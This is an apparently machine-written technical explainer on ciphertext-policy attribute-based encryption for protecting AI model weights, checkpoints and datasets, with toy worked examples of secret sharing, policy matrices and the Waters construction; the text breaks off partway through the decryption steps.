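# Ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption for controlling access to AI model weights, checkpoints and datasets

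## Background: encrypted model files, data keys and secret sharing

Ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption (CP-ABE) is public-key encryption in which the person encrypting a file also writes into it a rule about who may open it, such as "weights engineer AND high clearance". Each reader's key carries certified labels and opens the file only if those labels satisfy the rule. This would suit AI developers because some of their files are very valuable and the people who need them change from month to month. CP-ABE builds on three older tools: envelope encryption, secret sharing and pairings on elliptic curves.

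### Model artifacts and why their owners encrypt them

A model artifact is a valuable file from AI development. It may hold a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour), a checkpoint (a snapshot from which a training run can resume) or a dataset. These files are large. Anthropic mentions "multi-terabyte model weights" in its February 2026 risk report. It limits how fast data can leave its sensitive networks, so that copying files this large takes a thief longer and is easier to notice.

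Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, and can strip out its safeguards. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cites misuse and intellectual property as reasons to protect weights. It identifies the finished weights as an attacker's most likely immediate target, but holds that the data and the earlier stages of training need protection too. Checkpoints are easy to overlook because a long training run leaves many of them. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that operators treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

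Most of this guidance bases access on least privilege. In the DeepMind paper's version, only people who need the weights get access, and only for as long as they need it. This is difficult because many teams work on a large model, so many people need access at some point. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends restricting access by role and privilege, and encrypting weights both at rest (in storage) and in transit. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on security practices extends the advice to backups and suggests a strong standard such as AES-256, a widely used cipher with a 256-bit key.

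Encryption at rest protects the contents of stored files. Someone who copies a file from a storage bucket, a backup tape or a discarded disk gets only ciphertext, the scrambled form, and needs a key to read it. This doesn't protect a model while it is running. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, calls for tamper protection on the chips themselves because sensitive data must exist unencrypted during computation. Encryption at rest also doesn't stop an attacker from training an imitation on the model's answers.

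Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, and a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that the company still listed this control in August. The company says it aims to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes state attackers with novel exploits and "sophisticated insiders", a term that in the February report covers anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of 5 on RAND's scale for weight security. Anthropic disputes the assessment, saying RAND made it without access to the company's internal systems. Insiders matter most for encryption because they will have the keys.

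### Envelope encryption

Nobody encrypts a terabyte with an elaborate scheme. Owners use a fast symmetric cipher, one in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, and put the elaborate part around that key. This is envelope encryption, and Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* sets it out in four steps:

1. The owner generates a fresh random key on the local machine. This is the data key.
2. The owner encrypts the file with the data key. Google Cloud recommends AES-256 in Galois/Counter Mode, which also reveals whether anyone has altered the ciphertext.
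3. A second key, the key-encryption key, encrypts ("wraps") the data key. The second key stays inside a central key management service and never leaves it.
4. The owner stores the wrapped data key near the encrypted file.

To read the file, a user fetches the encrypted file and the wrapped data key, asks the service to unwrap the key, and decrypts the file locally. The service handles only the small key. Google Cloud's service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, so passing a 1 TB checkpoint through it directly would take about 15 million requests, while unwrapping the data key takes one.

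Once a terabyte file is encrypted, the owner controls who can read it by controlling who can obtain its data key, which is 32 bytes long for AES-256. The owner can admit a new reader by wrapping the data key again, without changing the large file. The drawback is that a limit on outgoing bandwidth does little to stop the theft of such a small key. A thief who starts with nothing must still copy the terabyte as well, but one who already has an old backup of the encrypted file needs only the key.

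Google Cloud's design keeps the access rule in the service's permission system. An administrator lists the accounts that may use the key-encryption key, and the service checks each request against the list. This works well for a company whose staff all work online with one cloud provider, because it gives the company a single place to restrict and audit access. However, the service must be reachable whenever anyone needs the file, and anyone who can edit the permissions can grant access to anybody. CP-ABE keeps the first two steps but replaces the wrapping. The wrapped data key becomes a header, a small ciphertext that contains the access rule and is stored beside the artifact.

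### Public-key encryption and a checkpoint with a rule

Ordinary public-key encryption can also wrap a data key, without a key service. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for them, and a private key, which they keep secret and use to decrypt it. To send a file to a colleague, the file's owner wraps the data key under the colleague's public key and stores the wrapped key with the file. This works well when the owner knows who the recipients are.

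Suppose instead that the file is a 1 TB checkpoint and that the owner wants to admit people by their credentials, under this policy:

weights-engineer AND (clearance-high OR incident-response)

Each of the three labels is an attribute, something that a responsible party has certified about a person or machine. The policy is a Boolean rule over attributes. Ada is a weights engineer with no other attribute, so she meets the first condition but fails the second. Ben has high clearance but is not a weights engineer, so he fails the first. Cass is a weights engineer with high clearance and meets both. A weights engineer on the incident-response team would also qualify without high clearance, which is useful when something goes wrong with a run overnight.

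Security planners already want similar rules. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level, and require at least one person from the top level to take part in any operation on the weights.

With public-key encryption, the owner has to turn the access rule into a list of names. If 200 people qualify today, the owner encrypts the data key 200 times, once for each person. *Overview and Considerations of Access Control Based on Attribute Encryption* (Hu, 2023), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes public-key encryption as "all-or-nothing", meaning that a key either opens a piece of data or does not, and different data need different keys. Hu explains that the work of distributing keys grows with the number of users in public-key encryption, but with the number of attributes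 in attribute-based encryption.

Hu's efficiency argument is aimed at sensor networks and other constrained systems. It is weak for a checkpoint, because two hundred wrapped keys take up well under a megabyte, next to a terabyte of ciphertext. Hu's other point, that the keys are not tied to the attributes or the policy, matters more here. An engineer who joins next week and meets every requirement cannot open the file until somebody with the data key wraps it again for them. The owner may not even know the names of the people who qualify, for instance if an outside firm supplies the incident responders. Somebody also has to keep the list consistent with the policy for every stored checkpoint, including old ones that are easy to forget.

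A repair that gives each attribute its own key pair is vulnerable to collusion, in which several holders pool their keys to open what none of them could open alone. All weights engineers would share one private key, and everybody with high clearance would share another. The owner wraps the data key under the weights-engineer key and then wraps the result under the clearance-high key, with a second copy for incident response. Cass can remove both layers, but so can Ada and Ben together. Ben removes the outer layer and sends the result to Ada, who removes the inner one and recovers the data key for a file that neither of them may read. Layers of ordinary encryption cannot prevent this. Sharing keys also means that when one weights engineer leaves, all the others need a new key.

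### Shamir's secret sharing

An owner who wants several people to act together can use a two-person rule, which can be enforced in two ways. Software can refuse to release a key until a second employee approves, but the whole key still exists somewhere, and an attacker who controls the software can take it. Alternatively, the owner can split the key so that no single person or machine has the whole key. Thiergart and colleagues accept either method for operations on weights and on the keys that protect them.

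The standard way to split a key is a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979. It divides a secret among n people so that any t of them can recover it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. The scheme works because t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1, just as two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola.

The arithmetic takes place modulo a prime p, which means that every result is replaced by its remainder on division by p. The owner (or "dealer") puts the secret s in the constant term of a polynomial and picks the other coefficients at random:

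f(x) = s + c₁x + c₂x² + … + c₍t−1₎x^(t−1) mod p

Person number i receives the share f(i). The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

Take p = 17, a secret of 5, and a 2-of-3 scheme. The polynomial is a line, and suppose that the random slope comes out as 3, so that f(x) = 5 + 3x. The three shares are

f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11, f(3) = 14.

Any two people can find f(0) as a weighted sum of their shares. In a group that has come together, the weight for person i is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other members j. For persons 1 and 2 the weights are 2/(2 − 1) = 2 and 1/(1 − 2) = −1, which gives

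2·8 − 1·11 = 5.

Persons 2 and 3 have the weights 3 and −2, and 3·11 − 2·14 = 5. Persons 1 and 3 have the weights 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 means multiplying by the inverse of 2, which is 9 because 2·9 = 18 leaves remainder 1. The weights are therefore 3·9 = 27, which reduces to 10, and −9, which reduces to 8. The sum is 10·8 + 8·14 = 192 = 11·17 + 5, so the answer is again 5.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Person 1 knows that the line passes through the point (1, 8). If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8; if it were 1, the slope would be 7. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, every candidate remains as likely as before, however much computing power Person 1 has. For a real data key, the dealer uses a prime a little above 2^256, and each share is about as long as the key itself.

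The recovery weights depend only on which people are present, not on the values of their shares, so each group recovers the key with a fixed linear formula. This property lets cryptographers extend the idea from "any t people" to Boolean rules such as the one on the checkpoint. Shamir's shares alone carry no information about roles. If Ada, Ben and Cass had one each, Ada and Ben could recover the key as easily as any other pair.

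### Pairings

The last ingredient is elliptic-curve cryptography, which allows arithmetic on numbers that stay hidden. It works in a group, a set of curve points with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Here g is a fixed starting element, and g^a is the result of combining a copies of g. Computing g^a from a is quick even when a has 77 digits. Recovering a from g^a is the discrete logarithm problem, which Hu lists among the hard problems on which this kind of cryptography relies (Hu writes the same operation as repeated addition). A person can therefore publish g^a without revealing a.

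Numbers hidden as exponents can still be added, because g^a · g^b = g^(a+b), so Shamir's weighted sum works on them. In a group with 17 elements, someone who receives only g^8 and g^11 can compute (g^8)^2 · (g^11)^(−1) = g^(16−11) = g^5, which is the toy secret in hidden form. Anyone could find the exponents by trial in a group this small, but real groups have around 2^256 elements. Nobody knows an efficient way to multiply hidden numbers, that is, to compute g^(ab) from g^a and g^b, in a well-chosen group.

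A pairing, written e, takes two group elements and returns an element of a second group, in which the two hidden exponents appear multiplied together:

e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab)

It can do this only once, because the result lies in the second group and e accepts inputs only from the first.

For example, e(g^3, g^4) and e(g^2, g^6) both equal e(g, g)^12, and anyone can check that they match without learning any of the four exponents. CP-ABE needs this single multiplication because decryption must combine a hidden number in the header with a hidden number in the reader's key.

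## What ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption is

Cryptographers define CP-ABE by the inputs and outputs of four algorithms and by a game that an attacker must be unable to win. Schemes can meet this definition using different kinds of algebra. The first schemes used pairings, while *Ciphertext-Policy ABE for NC^1 Circuits with Constant-Size Ciphertexts from Succinct LWE* (2026) uses lattices.

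### The four algorithms

Ladd, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Portunus*, describe a CP-ABE system that controls which of a large network company's data centres can use its customers' keys. They set out the four algorithms as follows:

- **Setup(λ) → (MPK, MSK)** takes a security parameter λ, which determines how hard the scheme is to break. It returns a master public key, which everyone may see, and a master secret key.
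- **KeyGen(MSK, S) → SK** takes the master secret key and a set of attributes S. It returns an attribute key for that set.
- **Encrypt(MPK, A, M) → CT** takes the master public key, a policy A and a message M. It returns a ciphertext.
- **Decrypt(SK, CT) → M** takes an attribute key and a ciphertext. It returns the message if the key's attributes satisfy the ciphertext's policy, and otherwise fails.

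The example checkpoint has the policy weights-engineer AND (clearance-high OR incident-response). The key authority checks people's attributes and issues their keys. It runs Setup once, publishes the master public key and keeps the master secret key private. It then runs KeyGen for each member of staff. Ada gets a key for {weights-engineer}, Ben gets one for {clearance-high} and Cass gets one for {weights-engineer, clearance-high}.

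The checkpoint's owner runs Encrypt on the file's data key with the policy to produce the header. Cass runs Decrypt on the header, recovers the data key and opens the file. Ada and Ben also run Decrypt, but they don't recover the key.

The owner needed only public information to do this, and never had to contact the key authority or learn Cass's name. The authority issued the keys without knowing which files existed. An engineer who joins next week therefore gets one key that opens every old checkpoint whose policy she meets. This also makes a loose policy dangerous, because it admits people the owner never had in mind who will qualify years later.

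### The security game

Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters (2007), in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, define security through a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the scheme:

1. The challenger runs Setup and gives the attacker the master public key.
2. The attacker asks for attribute keys for any sets of attributes, as many as they like, and receives them.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length and a challenge policy that none of those sets satisfies. The challenger flips a coin, encrypts one of the messages under the policy and hands over the ciphertext.
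4. The attacker may ask for more keys, as long as none of the new sets satisfies the policy either.
5. The attacker guesses which message the challenger encrypted.

A random guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the probability of a correct guess minus 1/2. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage.

This definition includes collusion resistance because its restriction on keys applies to each key separately. An attacker can request Ada's key and Ben's key and then choose the checkpoint's policy as the challenge, since neither key satisfies that policy alone. If the two keys together could open the header, the attacker would guess right every time and the scheme would fail the definition. A scheme that gives each attribute its own key pair fails in this way after two requests. *Provably Secure Ciphertext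 Policy ABE* (Cheung and Newport, 2007) also notes that collusion resistance follows from the attacker's freedom to request many keys.

Bethencourt and colleagues count a system as attribute-based encryption only if users cannot pool their keys to decrypt data that none of them could decrypt alone. They therefore exclude an earlier system that its designers had called a form of CP-ABE.

The attacker in the game may have keys from almost the entire staff, but the guarantee holds only if none of those keys satisfies the policy. It therefore doesn't cover the case where Cass, whose key does satisfy the policy, opens the header herself and sends Ada the data key.

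Papers also differ in how much freedom they give the attacker. Cheung and Newport require the attacker to name the challenge policy before seeing the public key, which they needed for their proof, and the 2026 lattice scheme does the same. This "selective" game is weaker, since a real thief can study the public key before choosing a target. A stronger game also lets the attacker have other ciphertexts decrypted. This matters if, for example, a company runs a service that decrypts headers on request, because an attacker could submit altered headers and learn from the responses.

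### From fuzzy identities to policies

Attribute-based encryption grew out of identity-based encryption, which Shamir proposed in 1984. The sender encrypts directly to a name, such as an email address, and an authority gives the person with that name the matching private key. In *Fuzzy Identity-Based Encryption*, posted in 2004 and published in 2005, Sahai and Waters replaced the single name with a set of attributes and allowed inexact matches. A key for one set opens a ciphertext made for another if the two sets share at least d attributes.

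"Fuzzy Identity-Based Encryption" describes two uses for its scheme. The first is biometrics. Two scans of the same iris are never quite identical, so a key made from one scan has to work for a message encrypted to a slightly different one. The second is what the paper calls attribute-based encryption. The head of a computer science department could encrypt a document to "hiring-committee", "faculty" and "systems", and anyone with all three attributes could read it.

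A single threshold makes a poor access rule, however, and the authority fixes d when it runs Setup. Suppose d is 2 and the checkpoint's owner encrypts the data key to all three labels in the policy. Cass can decrypt it, as intended, but so can an incident responder with high clearance who is not a weights engineer, because any two labels are enough. The owner can prevent this by encrypting the data key twice, once to {weights-engineer, clearance-high} and once to {weights-engineer, incident-response}. A rule that requires three labels at once would then need either a second system with a different d, or a higher d from the start and dummy attributes that every user has.

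In *Attribute-Based Encryption for Fine-Grained Access Control of Encrypted Data*, Goyal, Pandey and colleagues (2006) replaced the threshold with a tree of AND, OR and "k of n" gates. The tree is in the reader's key, and the person encrypting only labels the data with attributes. They called this key-policy ABE and named the reverse arrangement ciphertext-policy ABE, but did not construct a scheme for it.

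Bethencourt and colleagues published the first construction a year later. The reversal required new mathematics. In the two earlier schemes, the authority splits a secret separately in each user's key, so pieces of different keys can't be combined. In CP-ABE, the encryptor splits the secret in the ciphertext, which is the same for every reader, so the authority has to tie the pieces of each key together in another way.

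### Who decides access

The three kinds of encryption put the access decision in different hands.

| Kind | The ciphertext has | The key has | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-based | a name | a name | The person encrypting names the reader |
| Key-policy | attributes of the data | a policy | The key authority, when it issues the key |
| Ciphertext-policy | a policy | attributes of the holder | The person encrypting writes the rule, and the key authority certifies who meets it |

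Key-policy encryption suits data that arrives in bulk when different people need different parts of it. Goyal and colleagues propose it for audit logs, where an investigator might get a key for one range of dates and one part of the network. A developer could use it the same way for a large collection of datasets labelled by source and sensitivity. But, as Bethencourt and colleagues point out, the person encrypting can influence who reads the data only by choosing its labels, and must trust the authority to give the right policies to the right people.

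The team that trained a model usually knows best how sensitive a checkpoint is, and CP-ABE lets that team write the policy for who can decrypt it. The team's control is only partial, because the key authority decides who counts as a weights engineer. Even a careful policy gives little protection if the authority certifies the wrong person.

CP-ABE can also work as identity-based encryption, because a name can be an attribute. In an example from Bethencourt and colleagues, an FBI agent encrypts a memo for the public corruption offices in Knoxville and San Francisco, managers above level 5, and one consultant identified by name.

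### "Not a contractor"

Most of the early schemes cannot express a policy such as weights-engineer AND NOT contractor, because their policies are monotone. *Fast Revocable Attribute-Based Encryption with Data Integrity for Internet of Things* (2025) gives the usual definition, which is that a set of attributes that satisfies a monotone policy still satisfies it when more attributes are added. The example policy is not monotone, because {weights-engineer} satisfies it and {weights-engineer, contractor} does not.

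The limit comes from secret sharing. Ostrovsky, Sahai and Waters (2007), in *Attribute-Based Encryption with Non-Monotonic Access Structures*, explain that a participant can always withhold a share and act as if absent. Similarly, a contractor could leave the "contractor" piece of their key unused.

The simplest remedy is to use a positive attribute. The authority certifies permanent staff as "employee", and the policy becomes weights-engineer AND employee. This works in every scheme and fails safely, because anyone the authority forgets to label can't decrypt. The general version gives every attribute an explicit opposite, such as "not-contractor". That doubles the number of attributes, and whenever the company adds one, everyone who lacks it needs a new key that includes the opposite.

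Other schemes support NOT directly. Ostrovsky and colleagues built one for key-policy encryption. Cheung and Newport's CP-ABE scheme allows policies that join positive and negative attributes with AND. Each key has a component for every attribute in the system, positive if the holder has the attribute and negative if not. A contractor's key has no negative component for "contractor", so the contractor can't satisfy "NOT contractor" by leaving out part of the key. However, the ciphertext grows with the total number of attributes in the system, even when the policy mentions only two.

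Ladd and colleagues found a problem with how schemes interpret NOT. Their attributes are pairs of a label and a value, such as "country: Japan". In many schemes, "not country: Japan" is true of any key without that exact pair, including a key with no country at all. Suppose a company issues keys for a year, then introduces the label "employment". Every contractor with an old key could open a file with the policy "not employment: contractor", because none of the old keys has an employment label. Portunus attaches the NOT to the value. To satisfy "employment: not contractor", a key must have an employment label with some other value, so the old keys fail until the authority replaces them.

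Cloudflare, which runs Portunus, offers such policies to its customers. One example in its documentation keeps a private key in the European Union but out of France. The underlying scheme allows each label only once per key, which would be awkward for an AI developer whose engineers work on several projects, because each project would need its own label. For a simple rule such as excluding contractors, requiring an "employee" attribute is easier to get right than using any form of NOT.

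### "Clearance at least 3"

A basic CP-ABE scheme can check whether a key has an attribute, but it cannot check whether one number is larger than another. Bethencourt and colleagues solve this by writing numbers in binary and making each bit an ordinary attribute.

Take clearance levels from 0 to 7, which fit in three bits worth four, two and one. Level 4 is 100 in binary, so a person at level 4 gets the attributes "fours=1", "twos=0" and "ones=0". A number is at least 3 if its fours bit is 1, or if its other two bits are both 1. "Clearance at least 3" therefore becomes

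fours=1 OR (twos=1 AND ones=1).

Levels 4 to 7 satisfy the first part, and level 3 (011) satisfies the second. Level 2 (010) fails because its ones bit is 0, and level 1 (001) fails because its twos bit is 0.

This encoding works only if the scheme is collusion-resistant. A person at level 2 has "twos=1" and a person at level 1 has "ones=1", so if they could pool their keys, they would pass as level 3.

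"Less than" comparisons use the attributes for zero bits. "Clearance below 3" becomes fours=0 AND (twos=0 OR ones=0), which needs no NOT because each zero is itself an attribute. A comparison with a fixed n-bit number takes at most n gates. For a handful of clearance levels, an authority could just as well give a person at level 4 the labels "at least 1" to "at least 4", and a policy would need only one of them. Binary is more useful for large numbers such as dates, including expiry dates for keys.

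Users don't have to write these formulas by hand, because Bethencourt and colleagues released a toolkit, cpabe, that translates comparisons automatically. In their demonstration, a company encrypts a security report for certain system administrators and business staff. System administrators can read it if they were hired before 2000 or are on the security team. Business staff can read it if they meet two of three conditions: being at executive level 5 or higher, belonging to the audit group, and belonging to the strategy team. Kevin, a level 7 executive on the strategy team, can open the report. The "two of three" gate counts the conditions a single user meets, so he doesn't need a second person. Sara, a newly hired system administrator who isn't on the security team, can't open it.

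### Who can read the policy

In the standard definition, the ciphertext contains the policy, so anyone who copies the file can read the policy. The security game does not test whether a scheme hides the policy, because the attacker chooses the policy and the challenger uses it whichever message it encrypts.

A thief who gets the example checkpoint's header learns that weights engineers with high clearance can open the file, and therefore whom to bribe or hack. The thief also learns that incident responders who are weights engineers don't need the clearance, which may make them easier targets. Policies that contain project names could reveal unannounced work. Exposing the policy is a minor concern for files that never leave a company's own network, where many people know the access rules anyway, but it is more serious for backups held by an outside storage provider.

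Some schemes hide part of the policy. *PriSrv+*, a 2026 paper on wireless service discovery, describes the common compromise, which hides attribute values but leaves attribute names visible. In its example, "Role: Admin AND Department: Research OR Level: Confidential" appears to outsiders as "Role AND Department OR Level". The visible names make it efficient to match a key against the policy. Nishide, Yoneyama and Ohta (2009), in *Attribute-Based Encryption with Partially Hidden Ciphertext Policies*, aim to hide more from readers, so that even someone who decrypts successfully learns nothing about the policy except that her key satisfies it. An owner with an ordinary scheme can get some of the benefit by using meaningless codes as attribute names, although any insider who knows the codes can still read the policy.

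### Passing on part of a key

Bethencourt and colleagues add an optional fifth algorithm:

**Delegate(SK, S̃) → S̃K** takes an attribute key SK for a set S, along with a subset S̃ of S, and returns a key for S̃.

Suppose that Cass also has the attribute "security-team" and wants a server to test checkpoints overnight. She runs Delegate and gives the server a key for {weights-engineer, clearance-high}. She can do this without the key authority, but she cannot add an attribute that she lacks. The server can open the checkpoint, but not files that only the security team may read. Anyone who breaks into the server gets only its key, which has fewer attributes than Cass's.

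When Delegate makes a new key from part of Cass's key, it mixes in fresh randomness, so delegated keys are as resistant to pooling as keys from the authority. If Cass instead copied her "weights-engineer" piece to one machine and her "clearance-high" piece to another, the two machines could combine them and open the checkpoint.

Delegation is safe in this form because the policies are monotone, so removing attributes from a key never lets it open more files. Delegation would be unsafe if policies could include a NOT that is satisfied when an attribute is missing. A contractor could then delegate to themselves a key without the "contractor" attribute and open files that were meant to exclude contractors.

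A delegated key works like one the authority issued, but the authority has no record of it. A company that allows delegation can't treat its list of issued keys as a complete list of the keys in use.

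## How a policy is built into the ciphertext

To encrypt under a policy, the owner of an artifact splits a random number into shares, one for each attribute the policy mentions, and hides the shares in the header. A key holder whose attributes satisfy the policy can combine enough shares to recover the data key. The scheme extends Shamir's method to split the number and uses pairings to hide the shares. Each attribute key contains its own random number, so shares opened with different people's keys do not combine.

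### Splitting a secret with a matrix

Shamir's scheme handles rules of the form "any t people". Linear secret sharing handles any rule made of ANDs and ORs. Waters (2011), in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption: An Expressive, Efficient, and Provably Secure Realization*, uses it to write policies over attributes. A linear secret sharing scheme works modulo a prime p and has four parts:

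- A matrix M with ℓ rows and n columns. Each row has a label, which in CP-ABE is an attribute.
- A column of numbers v = (s, r₂, …, rₙ). The first is the secret, and the person encrypting picks the others at random.
- The shares, which are the entries of the product Mv. To get the share λᵢ for row i, multiply each entry of the row by the matching entry of v and add up the results. The share belongs to the attribute that labels the row.
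- Recombination weights ωᵢ. For every set of attributes that satisfies the policy, there are fixed numbers ωᵢ that make the weighted sum of that set's shares equal to s.

Shamir's 2-of-3 split of the number 5 fits this description. Its matrix has the rows (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), one for each person, and v is (5, 3). Multiplying each row by v gives 8, 11 and 14, the same shares as before.

Recombination weights exist when the available rows can be combined into the row (1, 0, …, 0), because multiplying that row by v gives s. A computer can find them quickly by solving a few linear equations. These equations involve only the matrix and the choice of rows, so a reader can compute the recombination weights without knowing any share.

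If a set of attributes does not satisfy the policy, its rows cannot be combined into (1, 0, …, 0). Waters uses the standard fact that there is then a vector w that starts with −1 and gives 0 when multiplied by any of the set's rows. Adding a nonzero multiple of w to v changes the secret but not the set's shares. Every possible secret therefore fits those shares equally well, as in Shamir's scheme.

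### From the checkpoint's policy to a matrix

Lewko and Waters, in *Decentralizing Attribute-Based Encryption*, are the source of a simple method for turning a policy into a matrix. Alsharif, Shafee and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Signcryption Scheme with Efficient Revocation*, set it out step by step. Draw the policy as a tree, with an AND or OR gate at each fork and an attribute at the end of each branch. Give the gate at the top the vector (1) and work downwards:

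- An OR gate passes its own vector to both of its branches.
- An AND gate first pads its vector with zeros to the current width of the matrix. One branch gets this vector with a 1 added at the end. The other gets all zeros with a −1 at the end. The matrix is now one column wider.

The vectors that reach the attributes are the rows of the matrix, padded with zeros where they are too short.

At an AND gate, the two branches' vectors add up to the gate's own vector followed by a 0, so a reader who has both branches can rebuild the gate's share. One branch is not enough, because the new column adds a fresh random number that only the other branch can cancel.

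The example policy is weights-engineer AND (clearance-high OR incident-response), and it takes three steps:

1. The AND gate at the top has the vector (1).
2. One of its branches is weights-engineer, which gets (1, 1). The other is the OR gate, which gets (0, −1).
3. The OR gate passes (0, −1) to clearance-high and to incident-response.

The matrix has two columns, so v has two entries, the secret s and one random number r. Take p = 17 again, with s = 5 and r = 9.

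| Attribute | Row | Share | Share modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights-engineer | (1, 1) | s + r | 14 |
| clearance-high | (0, −1) | −r | 8 |
| incident-response | (0, −1) | −r | 8 |

Cass's two shares are 14 and 8, which add up to 22. Dividing by 17 leaves remainder 5, so s is 5. Ada has only the 14, which is consistent with every possible s, each paired with a different r. Ben can work out from his 8 that r is 9, but that doesn't help him find s. A colleague with both high clearance and the incident-response attribute would have two copies of the same share, 8.

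For someone with all three attributes, adding every share gives 14 + 8 + 8 = 30, which leaves remainder 13, not the secret. That person must therefore leave out one of the two 8s by giving it a recombination weight of 0. With this method the recombination weights can all be 0 or 1, so recovering the secret takes only addition.

Number comparisons work in the same way once they have become ANDs and ORs of bits. "Weights-engineer AND clearance at least 3" turns into

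weights-engineer AND (fours=1 OR (twos=1 AND ones=1)).

This policy has a second AND gate, so the matrix gets a third column. The rows are (1, 1, 0) for weights-engineer, (0, −1, 0) for fours=1, (0, −1, 1) for twos=1 and (0, 0, −1) for ones=1. With v = (5, 9, 4), the shares modulo 17 are 14, 8, 12 and 13. A weights engineer at level 4 adds 14 + 8 = 22, which reduces to 5. One at level 3 has twos=1 and ones=1, and adds 14 + 12 + 13 = 39, which also reduces to 5. One at level 2 lacks the share for ones=1, and 14 + 12 = 26 reduces to 9 instead of 5.

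The matrix has one row for each time the policy mentions an attribute, so the wording of the policy affects how much computation and storage it requires. The policy "(weights-engineer AND clearance-high) OR (weights-engineer AND incident-response)" admits the same people as the example policy but needs four rows instead of three.

### Access trees and "k of n" gates

The 2007 scheme of Bethencourt and colleagues stores the policy as a tree, called an access tree, instead of a matrix, and applies Shamir's scheme separately at each gate. Each gate has a polynomial whose value at 0 is the number being split there. The gate's first branch gets the polynomial's value at 1, the second its value at 2, and so on. An AND gate with two branches uses a straight line, so both values are needed to find the value at 0. An OR gate uses a constant, so each branch gets the number itself.

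For the example policy, let the polynomial at the top be 5 + 9x modulo 17. The first branch, weights-engineer, has the share 5 + 9 = 14. The second branch, the OR gate, has the share 5 + 18 = 23, which is 6 modulo 17, and both of its attributes receive this same share. Cass recovers the secret with Shamir's recombination weights for points 1 and 2, which are 2 and −1. The result is 2·14 − 6 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17.

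This is linear secret sharing in another notation. A matrix with the rows (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 2) gives the same shares for the same v = (5, 9). A policy can therefore have several matrices, which differ in their shares and recombination weights but let the same holders decrypt.

The tree can also handle a gate such as "2 of 3", which the method of Lewko and Waters cannot take directly. The owner must first write it out as (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C), which has six rows. A "5 of 10" gate written out this way has 252 groups of five, or 1,260 rows. A polynomial of degree 4 enforces the same gate with ten shares.

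*Efficient Generation of Linear Secret Sharing Scheme Matrices from Threshold Access Trees* (Liu, Cao and Wong, 2010) introduced a conversion that accepts threshold gates directly and produces much smaller matrices. For policies with only ANDs and ORs, the matrices are no larger than those from the older conversion. *Efficient and Expressive Public Key Authenticated Encryption with Keyword Search* (2025) calls the two conversions the most common and picks the newer one, partly because it supports thresholds.

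Users of CP-ABE software don't see how the policy is built into the ciphertext. In Charm, a library for prototyping cryptography, *abenc_bsw07* (Akinyele, 2011) implements the 2007 scheme, and the person encrypting types a policy such as "((four or three) and (three or one))".

### The Waters construction

If the header listed the shares openly, anyone could add them up. Each share must therefore be usable only with the matching attribute and the rest of the same person's key. Waters's main construction does this with a group of prime order p, a generator g and a pairing e.

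In Setup, the key authority picks two random exponents, α and a, and a random group element hₓ for every attribute x. It publishes

g, g^a, e(g, g)^α, and hₓ for every attribute x.

The master secret key is g^α.

In KeyGen, the authority picks a fresh random exponent t for each new key. The attribute key for a set S consists of

K = g^α · g^(at), L = g^t, and Kₓ = hₓ^t for every attribute x in S.

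In Encrypt, the owner turns the policy into a matrix, picks a random v = (s, r₂, …, rₙ) and computes the shares λᵢ. The owner also picks a random exponent uᵢ for each row. To encrypt a message m, the owner computes

C = m · e(g, g)^(αs) and C′ = g^s,

and, for each row i with its label x,

Cᵢ = g^(aλᵢ) · hₓ^(−uᵢ) and Dᵢ = g^(uᵢ).

All of these go into the header, along with the matrix and its labels.

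The message m is an element of the second group, which contains the pairing's outputs, so it cannot be a checkpoint or even an arbitrary 32-byte string. In practice the owner picks m at random and hashes it to get a 256-bit key, which can serve as the data key or encrypt it.

The factor e(g, g)^(αs) masks m. The owner computes it by raising the public value e(g, g)^α to the power s. Everyone else sees only g^s and cannot find s from it. The owner should delete s afterwards, because anyone who learned it could remove the mask without a key.

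Anyone with the master secret key g^α could also remove the mask by pairing that key with C′, since e(g^s, g^α) = e(g, g)^(αs). An ordinary holder's K is g^α multiplied by g^(at), and she cannot separate the two. When she pairs C′ with K, she gets the mask multiplied by an unwanted factor, e(g, g)^(ats). The rest of the header lets only holders whose attributes satisfy the policy compute this factor and divide it out.

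### Decryption step by step

Suppose that Cass has the header and her attribute key. She first pairs C′ with K:

e(C′, K) = e(g^s, g^(α+at)) = e(g, g)^(αs) · e(g, g)^(ats).

She then takes each row i that she needs, with its label x, and computes two pairings:

e(Cᵢ, L) = e(g^(aλᵢ) · hₓ^(−uᵢ), g^t) = e(g, g)^(atλᵢ) · e(hₓ, g)^(−uᵢt)

e(Dᵢ, Kₓ) = e(g^(uᵢ), hₓ^t) = e(hₓ, g)^(uᵢt).

When she multiplies these, the two factors with hₓ cancel and leave e(g, g)^(atλᵢ). Her share λᵢ is hidden in the exponent, multiplied by at.

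Next she raises each result to its recombination weight ωᵢ and multiplies them all. Multiplying adds the exponents, so she gets e(g, g) to the power at · (ω₁λ₁ + ω₂λ₂ + …). The sum in brackets is s, and the result is e(g, g)^(ats), the unwanted factor. She divides it out:

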